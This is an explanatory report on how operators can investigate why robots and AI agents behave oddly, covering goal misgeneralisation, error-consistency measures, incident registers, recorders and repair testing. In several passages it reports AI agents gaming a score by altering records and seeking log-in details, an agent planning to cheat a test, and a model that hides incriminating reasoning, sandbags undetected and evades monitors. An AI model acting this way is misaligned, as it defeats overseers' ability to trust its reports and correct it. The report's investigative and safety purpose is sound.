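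Later work supports the view that the training levels caused the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same outcome. When the coin could instead appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to handle coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. The failure is hard to put under a single label because it was both a training fault, since changing the training fixed it, and a goal fault, since the agent was pursuing the wrong thing.

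*CoinRun* (2023) shows how easily a success rate can hide a wrong goal. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. An agent that runs to the right gets many coins by accident, and the 3.63-point gap may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained by a different method went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, which is much better evidence that it was pursuing the coin than any overall score.

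These were small agents in simple games, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it happens in working robots. One could also object that "go right" is a habit the agent never learned to drop, not a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test, which compares the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following an arbitrary fixed policy.

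In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that an agent was pursuing a goal when it travelled efficiently to the place where its target used to be. The probability was about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and a hospital corridor is far too complicated for it. It also requires starting assumptions about which goals are likely.

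### Erratic errors and purposeful ones

An operator who has seen one strange event also has to ask whether it would happen again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They split a system's error into bias, the part that stays the same when one repeats the task, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

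"Error-incoherence" is the share of a system's total error that comes from variance. A system that scores 0 makes the same mistake every time, while the mistakes of one that scores 1 follow no pattern and cancel out on average.

Suppose three courier robots each make ten trips with a parcel for the pharmacy:

| Robot | Pharmacy | Ward | Kitchen | Lobby | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
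| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Intermittent | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |

These figures use the Brier score, one of several versions of the measure that Hägele and colleagues tried, with similar results. The score represents each trip as four numbers, 1 for the room the robot reached and 0 for each of the others. The error of a trip is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. A trip to the pharmacy has an error of 0, and a trip anywhere else has an error of 2 because two of the numbers are off by 1.

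The scattered robot missed the pharmacy on six trips out of ten, and each miss counts as an error of 2, so its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its trips average 0.4 for the pharmacy and 0.2 for each of the other three rooms. The bias² is the squared distance between that average and the correct answer, 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The remaining 0.72, or 60 per cent of the error, is variance.

Someone who sees a robot arrive in the kitchen only once cannot tell which of the three it is. The measure requires repeated attempts at the same task, and Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

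Researchers tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were right about equally often.

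Model size had a less uniform effect. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent ones on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

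Hägele and colleagues conclude in an accompanying blog post that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. The office robot that wrote a musical at its charging dock fits this description quite well. If they are right, when a robot does something baffling late in a long task, confusion is a more likely cause than a wrong goal.

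The intermittent robot is the main reason to hesitate before classifying such incidents. Suppose it heads for the kitchen whenever it hears laughter in the corridor, and people laugh on four of its ten trips. It goes to the same wrong place each time, yet its incoherence is 60 per cent, the same as the scattered robot's, because an aim triggered at random looks like random error. If the operator noticed the laughter and counted only those four trips, the incoherence would fall to zero. The result therefore depends on which circumstances the operator thinks to hold constant.

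A commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a critique by the forum user RobertM, considered the related possibility of a model that picks a goal at random and then pursues it. The commenter thought this model would be unstable, since it might pick another goal the next day and end up flailing. That is a fair reply if the goal keeps changing, but the intermittent robot has only one wrong destination.

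Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, argued in the same discussion that high variance would still be better, because the bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent across copies of a model or over time. This is a good point about danger, since forty couriers that wander off on different days do less damage than forty that all leave for the kitchen at once. But the argument does not help an operator find the cause, and the intermittent robot would need a different repair from the scattered one.

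Consistent errors don't necessarily serve a goal. Waymo's robotaxis reliably honked at any car that reversed too close, but they were only following a rule. RobertM points out that a broken model would count as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer, and that a model may also make consistent errors because it lacks an ability.

A system with a misaligned goal can also look erratic if the observer judges it by its actions instead of its results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face swapped programs, altered records and looked for log-in details, all to get the same passing score. Varied actions can be the best way to pursue an aim. In rock-paper-scissors, the game at which the robot Nico cheated, a good player chooses at random. Another commenter objected that the measure would treat such play as incoherent.

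*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain the finding about longer reasoning. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support more, so longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

The measure also leaves out how often a system fails. In RobertM's example, a model with tiny errors, almost all of them due to variance, would score as very incoherent even though it rarely failed. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had studied.

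Even truly erratic errors can have different causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, lists three. A courier robot that drives into a quarantined ward may have lost track of a warning it received an hour earlier, never checked the sign on the door, or considered the warning and judged the delivery more important. Only the last comes close to a misaligned goal. The post predicts that lost information is the most common cause in long tasks, which is plausible, but it reports no experiment.

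### What the registers record

An operator who cannot rerun an event may look for similar ones in a public register. The OECD monitor has a single entry for the dance at Haidilao and a robot in Houston, with the explanation that the robots "malfunctioned or were improperly operated". That wording covers both a fault in the robot and a mistake by the people using it. Haidilao denied that its robot had malfunctioned, and an employee blamed somebody's choice of dance.

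The entry's explanation for classifying the event as an incident is labelled as AI-generated. It treats the staff's need to restrain the robot as a sign of a malfunction or a failure of control, and it sets aside the restaurant's statement about the robot's surroundings on the grounds that this "does not negate the harm caused". That is reasonable if the only question is whether harm occurred, since the chopsticks flew regardless of the cause. But the restaurant's statement was about the cause, and the entry still describes the event as "involving AI malfunction".

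The entry lists object recognition and planning among the system's tasks, but if Haidilao's account is right, the robot was only playing back a stored dance. The page includes a warning not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members, but a researcher who downloaded the labels to count malfunctions could easily miss it.

OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* covers two crashes in one entry, both of which broke the glass of a bus shelter. Serve blamed failed sensors for the first, while Coco said that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the second shelter. The entry attributes both to "malfunction or operational failure" and classifies them together as an incident because they damaged property, although nobody was hurt.

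Sorting incidents by harm makes sense for a monitor that works from news articles, because a reporter can see whether glass broke but usually needs the company's logs to find out why. Regulators and other users of such registers also have good reason to care about harm first. Problems arise only when someone takes a harm label as an explanation of why the robot acted as it did.

The EU's AI Act starts from harm too. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

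- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and then to investigate the cause. It does not require an investigation if the harm is not serious.

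If the Cupertino dance had taken place in Paris, with a robot that the law treated as high-risk, a few spilled sauces would not have been a serious incident. If the same arm had knocked a pot of boiling broth over a diner, the provider would have had to report it. The robot, the dance, the distance to the table and the cause would have been the same in both cases.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A service robot would more likely belong to the second group, if it counts as high-risk at all, and one that only greets diners may not. Since the reporting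 rule covers only high-risk systems, it will have little effect before those dates.

Companies have no legal duty to report harmless oddities, and a monitor that relies on the press will include them only if news outlets found them amusing enough to cover. The OECD monitor has a separate "hazard" label for events that could have led to harm, but someone must first recognise the danger and write about it.

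Because of these gaps, the registers give a distorted picture of how common each cause is. Suppose a company's robots do 1,000 odd things in a year. Wrong sounds or faces make up 900 of these, and one in 100 of them leads to harm, perhaps because somebody steps back in surprise. The other 100 are navigation faults, and one in ten of them leads to harm. A register of harmful events would contain nine wrong sounds or faces and ten navigation faults. Navigation faults would make up more than half of the entries but only a tenth of the odd behaviour. An operator who used the register to judge a strange noise would take it far too seriously.

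A misaligned goal can also be mistaken for a harmless oddity, because it may do no harm at first. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, had hurt nobody and would not have met the EU's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI found them by going back through its own records after the attack. Most harmless oddities are likewise recorded only in the operator's own logs, which many operators have no reason to keep for long.

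## How an operator can find the cause

An operator who wants to know why a robot behaved oddly should start by saving its logs, because the robot may soon overwrite them. After that, the work can run from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. Make the machine safe and copy its records.
2. Establish what happened and who acted. A person at the controls would make every test of the robot's own software misleading.
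3. Check designed features and operating limits. An hour with the manual may save a week of experiments.
4. Replay the event unchanged. If the behaviour doesn't recur, the operator can't tell whether a later change removed it.
5. Change one thing at a time and compare the result with what each explanation predicts.
6. Look inside the model. This is slow, usually needs the developer's help and gives uncertain answers.
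7. Repair the fault and test again, including for faults that the first one was hiding.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise puts people's safety and the evidence first, and recommends validating a correction before the machine returns to service. Many inquiries can stop early. For example, a known rule and a crowded car park explained why Waymo's cars honked, so there was no need to examine a neural network.

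### Making the robot safe

Pressing the stop button may cause more harm than it prevents if the robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, so staff need to know beforehand whether to stop it, lower it or let it finish.

Investigating a robot's behaviour can also be dangerous. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many happened during troubleshooting. Most service robots are weaker than factory arms, but anyone inspecting a humanoid up close should first make sure it can't start moving again.

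Someone should then copy the records before restarting or updating the robot. A data recorder in a car may hold as little as 30 seconds of data, while one in an aircraft may hold 17 to 25 hours. The copy should include the version of every model and program, since a supplier can replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did.

### What a robot should record

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they considered it irresponsible to put a social robot to work without one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

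The draft has fields for the target position the software set for each motor and the position the motor reached, along with sensor readings, camera frames, sound, battery level, commands from people and the robot's replies. Each decision can be recorded with a code and a reason. For example, a wheeled robot turns left and stores code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected". Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

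Such records could show whether the humanoid in Cupertino was performing its "crazy dance" and whether anyone was steering the Optimus in Miami. But the draft makes nearly all these fields optional, including the decision and the reason for it.

The suggested recording intervals are also long. By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. A robot moving at 1 metre a second covers 2 metres between sensor records, and a slap at a table could happen entirely between them. Recording more often needs more storage, and at the draft's example size of 307,200 bytes a frame, one frame every ten seconds already takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day.

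A staged accident shows how much one missing sensor can matter. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out a story about a warehouse worker in a powered suit. The worker scuffles with a colleague, who falls, and a box later drops on the worker's face. Other volunteers, who did not know the story, then investigated using interviews and a recorder that stored 12 values a second.

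The investigators were confident about what had happened to the box, because every reading had dropped to zero when the suit lost power. They could not establish whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The recorder showed that the suit's arms did not move during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped it from recording the muscle sensor readings.

Video cannot replace data from the right sensor. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A small program trained on force data identified the cause 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for the best program trained on images. The test favoured force data because the researchers chose causes that a camera cannot see directly. Even so, a restaurant that saved only the video might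 never find out why its robot dropped a tray.

A robot with a language model needs further records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Records of the scaffold matter because the scaffold may fail to pass on an error message, and then even a model that is working properly will carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that operators may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply, and that agents' memory systems may not support an investigation.

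Recording people also intrudes on their privacy, especially in a hospital or near a school. As a compromise, an operator can keep detailed data for a few hours and save them permanently only after something unusual happens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists useful triggers for saving data, including near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries and corrections by staff. The operator could also add a button for staff to press when the robot does something odd.

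EU law will require some of this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. The Act does not yet specify how to prove which version of a model was running.

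### What happened and who acted

Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. In aviation they keep this work separate from blame so that staff will speak openly. A restaurant should do the same, because an employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to admit pressing the wrong button.

Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis. Investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but didn't, and link each one to its effects. They check each link by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the cause.

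In one fictional example, Rose, an elderly woman, falls while reaching into a high cupboard. Her care robot does not call for help, and a paramedic sees it moving around her flat, apparently aimlessly, which could seem like indifference to her. The records show that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. Regular disinfecting had also almost certainly damaged its sensors.

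Repairing the sensors alone would not have produced an alarm, because the alarm also depended on the hub. The robot had announced its connection problem aloud, but Rose probably did not understand the announcement. The investigators recommend adding a backup connection and sending such alerts to an engineer, and they advise the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot.

To find out who caused a strange gesture, the operator should put every incoming command on the same timeline as the robot's movements. If a command arrived just before the gesture, the operator should find its sender. The log may have gaps, so it helps to check it against a random sample of events from a video, much as METR traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. The operator should cut off outside access before testing the robot's own software.

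### Designed features and limits

The operator should next list every animation, sound and safety behaviour in the robot, with the event that triggers each one. If a feature matches the odd behaviour, the operator still needs to confirm from the log that that feature was active at the time.

The operating limits need the same attention. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the tools, loads, workspace, distance from people and supervision that a robot's safety case assumes, because a label such as "indoor operation" is too vague. Adding a table to an empty dining room can take a robot outside its specification.

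An operator can also check for recent changes, such as new sensors, software updates or different tasks. If a courier robot started bowing to patients the day after an update, the update is the obvious candidate, but the cause could also be another change made that day, such as the hospital moving its beds.

### Replaying the event and changing one thing

The first replay should use the same software, inputs and starting position, in a simulator or a closed area. Many learned systems behave differently from run to run, so one replay is rarely enough. If a robot bows in 30 per cent of replays and the operator makes a change that has no effect, the operator still has a 17 per cent chance of seeing no bow in five runs (0.7⁵). Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes nine runs.

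Changing one thing at a time shows which change mattered, but it can miss causes that only work together. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the problem (quoted by Ezell and colleagues). If no single change removes an odd behaviour, the operator should try pairs of changes.

The explanations make different predictions about four useful changes:

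| Change | Surroundings or designed feature | Interface fault | Learned habit | Misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the prompt or control | Continues | Stops | Usually continues | Continues, perhaps in a new form |
| Remove the payoff | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops, or the robot seeks the payoff elsewhere |
| Block the usual route | Stops, unless normal rerouting leads to the same place | Stops, or the robot repeats the faulty command | Stops, or the robot repeats the same act | The robot finds another way |
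| Change the setting | Stops if the trigger is absent | Continues wherever the same control is in use | Continues where something resembles the trigger | Continues by whatever means suit the new place |

These are tendencies, and each test can mislead:

- **Correcting the prompt or control.** It is better to take out the faulty instruction than to add a prohibition, which may only hide a habit, as the goblin ban did.
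- **Removing the payoff.** The operator may have guessed the wrong payoff, or the robot may not notice that it has gone. Removing the payoff can also remove the trigger for a habit. If a robot approaches laughing children, sending them indoors will stop it whether it wants their attention or just reacts to laughter.
- **Blocking the usual route.** Mobile robots normally reroute around obstacles, so a detour is suspicious only if it leads somewhere the operator did not send the robot. A robot with a misaligned goal may also fail to find another way.
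- **Changing the setting.** A new building changes the light, the floor and the people all at once. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a flawed planner can hide almost any goal, so all four tests are reliable only if the robot can detect the change and plan a response.

### An invented example: the drone and the playground

Suppose a delivery drone sometimes leaves its route to circle over children in a playground, though nobody has steered it there. Its operator considers four explanations. The drone may be designed to circle over open ground in gusty wind. Someone may have entered the wrong waypoint, which would be an interface fault. The drone may have picked up a habit of circling over moving people in training, because customers waved at it during practice deliveries. Or it may have acquired the goal of being near groups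 of people.

Based on past incidents, the operator estimates a 55 per cent chance that the drone's surroundings or a designed feature caused the behaviour, a 25 per cent chance that an interface fault did, 18 per cent for a learned habit and 2 per cent for a misaligned goal. The operator then closes the street the drone usually takes to the playground. On its next delivery, the drone reaches the children by another street and circles over them again.

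A wind feature or a wrong waypoint would rarely produce this detour, so the operator gives it a probability of 0.05 under each of those explanations. A habit would produce it more often, perhaps 0.3, because ordinary rerouting might bring the children into the camera's view. A goal of reaching them would very probably produce it, at 0.9. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood, and dividing by the total of 0.112, gives the new probabilities:

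| Explanation | Before | Likelihood of the detour | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings or designed feature | 55% | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 25% |
| Interface fault | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 11% |
| Learned habit | 18% | 0.3 | 0.0540 | 48% |
| Misaligned goal | 2% | 0.9 | 0.0180 | 16% |

A habit is now three times as likely as a misaligned goal, but a 16 per cent chance of the latter may still justify grounding the drone. Suppose a drone with this goal had a 1 in 50 chance of injuring a child during another week of flights. The risk from a misaligned goal alone would be 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032, or about 1 in 300. Few towns would accept that risk for a week of deliveries, and a drone that circles out of habit could also hurt someone.

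Grounding the drone also works whatever the cause. A no-fly zone over the playground would be enough if the problem were a wrong waypoint, but a drone that seeks out groups of people could go to the next park. If the operator is wrong about the goal, the drone can return to work the following week.

The figure of 16 per cent is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it. If the operator had started with 0.2 per cent for a misaligned goal and added the difference to habit, the result would be about 2 per cent. Starting with 5 per cent and subtracting the difference from habit would give about 35 per cent.

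An operator can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. If the drone makes the same detour the next day, repeating the calculation gives habit and goal a probability of 47 per cent each. But if the only open street passes the playground, the drone will fly past it every day whatever the cause, so the second detour adds almost no evidence.

A better next test would show whether the circling is a habit or a goal. On a closed field, the operator could put moving dummies well away from the delivery route and out of the camera's view. If the circling is a habit, the drone should fly straight to the customer, because nothing triggers it. A drone that leaves the route to look for the dummies would be much more worrying, because that would suggest the circling is a goal.

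### Faults between modules

A replay can fail even when every part of the robot reports success. *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the robot maker XPENG, examined the points where one module hands over to another. The study's robot finds a person, greets them, works out which object they are asking about (here, a car) and presents it.

The navigation module stopped the robot in the right place, whichever way it was facing, but the greeting module required it to face the person. In a separate test of this handover, 8 of 10 attempts failed before the researchers added a rule about direction. Neither module had a wrong goal, though a visitor might think a robot with its back turned was being rude.

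Li and colleagues compare what each module reports with an independent reconstruction of what happened, and match each kind of failure to a repair:

| What the records show | Repair |
|---|---|
| A module reports success, but its result is wrong | Change the rule for when it finishes |
| Its result is right, but the next module's starting conditions do not hold | Add the missing condition |
| Both modules report success and every listed condition holds, but the step fails | Add the condition that nobody listed, if there is one |
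| The handover was sound, but the next module failed while working | Improve that module |
| A condition held at first and then lapsed, for example because the person walked away | Monitor the condition throughout |

Sometimes adding conditions to a robot's rules won't fix the problem. To present the car, the robot had to stop inside a zone 30 centimetres wide, but its smallest step was 20 centimetres. That left a margin of 10 centimetres, about the size of its usual error, so it often missed the zone and needed smaller steps.

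In 20 simulated runs, 10 failed, and in 6 of those failures both neighbouring modules had reported success. The evidence from a physical robot is limited to 8 runs, of which 3 failed completely or partly. The automatic diagnosis of the handover agreed with the human one in 2 of those 3.

### What the robot writes about itself

If a language model plans the robot's actions, investigators can read the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat a test by skipping parts of it. They also cite a finding that penalising reasoning like this in training can teach a model to hide its bad behaviour. Clean reasoning may therefore only mean that training removed the evidence.

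OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning than they were with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

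Those results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on written reasoning. The admission is credible because a company has little to gain from announcing that its new model is harder to monitor.

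Incriminating reasoning is therefore stronger evidence for a misaligned goal than its absence is against one. Suppose the drone's planner wrote nothing incriminating. If a misaligned goal would show up in the planner's written reasoning 80 per cent of the time, and the other explanations never produce incriminating text, the probability of a misaligned goal falls from 16 to about 4 per cent. If the goal would show up only 30 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 12 per cent.

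Asking the model to diagnose itself afterwards can be even less reliable. Pathak and Krishna gave six models pictures of failed tasks and a list of causes that ended with "cannot be determined". In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they tested this way, the models chose that option 78 to 100 per cent of the time, but only 0 to 6 per cent of the time when it was at the top of the list. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause once they received the force data as text, so missing data were part of the problem.

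### A fault hidden by a backup

For a robot that runs on a neural network, an investigator can also change parts of the network and replay the event. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) explains why this test can wrongly rule out the component that caused the event. Most methods for studying networks show what a model has learned in general, while an investigator needs to know what caused a specific failure.

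Ko's toy robot starts 2 metres from a person and drives towards them at 1 metre a second. Coming within 30 centimetres counts as an incident. One component detects the person and calls for braking. A suppressor is supposed to block that signal only at certain times, but it is always on. A drive component speeds the robot up whenever it falls below 1 metre a second. With the suppressor set to s (1 for on, 0 for off) and the robot's speed at v, its acceleration is:

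a = −2(1 − s) + 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

With the suppressor on and the robot at full speed, both terms are zero. The robot never brakes, covers 1.7 metres and causes the incident after 1.7 seconds.

Turning off the suppressor, the obvious repair, only delays the incident. The robot brakes, but the drive pushes harder as it slows. The two forces balance at half a metre a second, so the robot still gets too close, after 3.3 seconds instead of 1.7. An investigator who checked only whether the incident still happened would wrongly conclude that the suppressor was not to blame.

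The drive is a backup cause that had no effect in the original event. To see the suppressor's effect, the investigator has to turn the suppressor off while holding the drive at its original value of zero. The robot then brakes to a halt after about 25 centimetres, which shows that the suppressor caused the incident. A lasting repair also has to deal with the drive.

Ko also measures how much a component contributed. The component's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k counts the component itself plus the fewest others that the investigator must change or hold fixed before the outcome depends on it. Here k is 2, one for the suppressor and one for the drive, so the suppressor's responsibility is 1/2. With ten backups it would be 1/11. This number is not a probability or a share of legal blame.

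Ko did not test the method on real robots. The method assumes a simulator that reproduces the event faithfully, and a real network may have millions of components that could act as backups. The decisive replay is also artificial, because the robot's drive would never stay idle after it had slowed down.

Hidden backups may be rare in practice. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that none of the 42 entries in its collection of public robot-accident records involved two causes that were each sufficient on their own. When several things had failed, the accident required all of them. But those records are mostly about industrial accidents, and investigators who stopped at the first sufficient cause would have missed any second one.

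### A repair that passes every test

*ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) shows that a successful repair does not prove the diagnosis was complete. Dan put known faults into the navigation software of simulated robots and asked AI models to repair them. A repair counted as successful if the robot then passed a set of checks hidden from the models, including 21 test missions.

In one example, the software had two faults. A setting for how hard the robot steered back to its route was ten times too low, so it turned sluggishly and missed points along the way. Someone had also deleted a limit that made it slow down while turning. The steering fault alone made the robot fail 6 of 21 missions, and both faults together made it fail 16. The missing limit alone caused no failures, because a robot that steers properly turns quickly anyway.

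The model Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the steering, and the robot then passed every mission even though the limit was still missing. If the steering weakened again, for instance after an update, the robot would swing much farther off its route than it should.

Dan analysed 50 tasks that each had two faults. The model's repairs passed in 49 of them, but only 17 removed both faults. The model did not necessarily overlook every fault it left behind. The instructions had asked for minimal fixes, and 18 of the 32 remaining faults were settings whose correct values the documentation did not state. When Dan dropped the request for minimal fixes, 24 of 50 repairs passed and removed both faults.

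The same example shows how a sensible test can mislead. Without access to the code, the model measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found it normal and ruled out the missing limit. But another line of code also capped the final speed, so the top speed would have been normal whether or not that limit was missing.

Dan then gave four models identical measurements of the faulty robots. The models named the cause in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also received a simulator's prediction for each possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94 tasks, largely because they only had to match the measurements to a list. Predictions the models made themselves did not detectably improve their results. Operators should also be wary of a prediction table based on judgement, and should simulate each explanation where they can before choosing a test.

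After a repair, the operator should rerun the original event and then vary it, for example with a heavier load, a slower turn or a weaker signal. Switching off possible backups one at a time in the simulator may also reveal a fault they were masking. The operator should keep the original event in the test set to rerun whenever a supplier updates the software.
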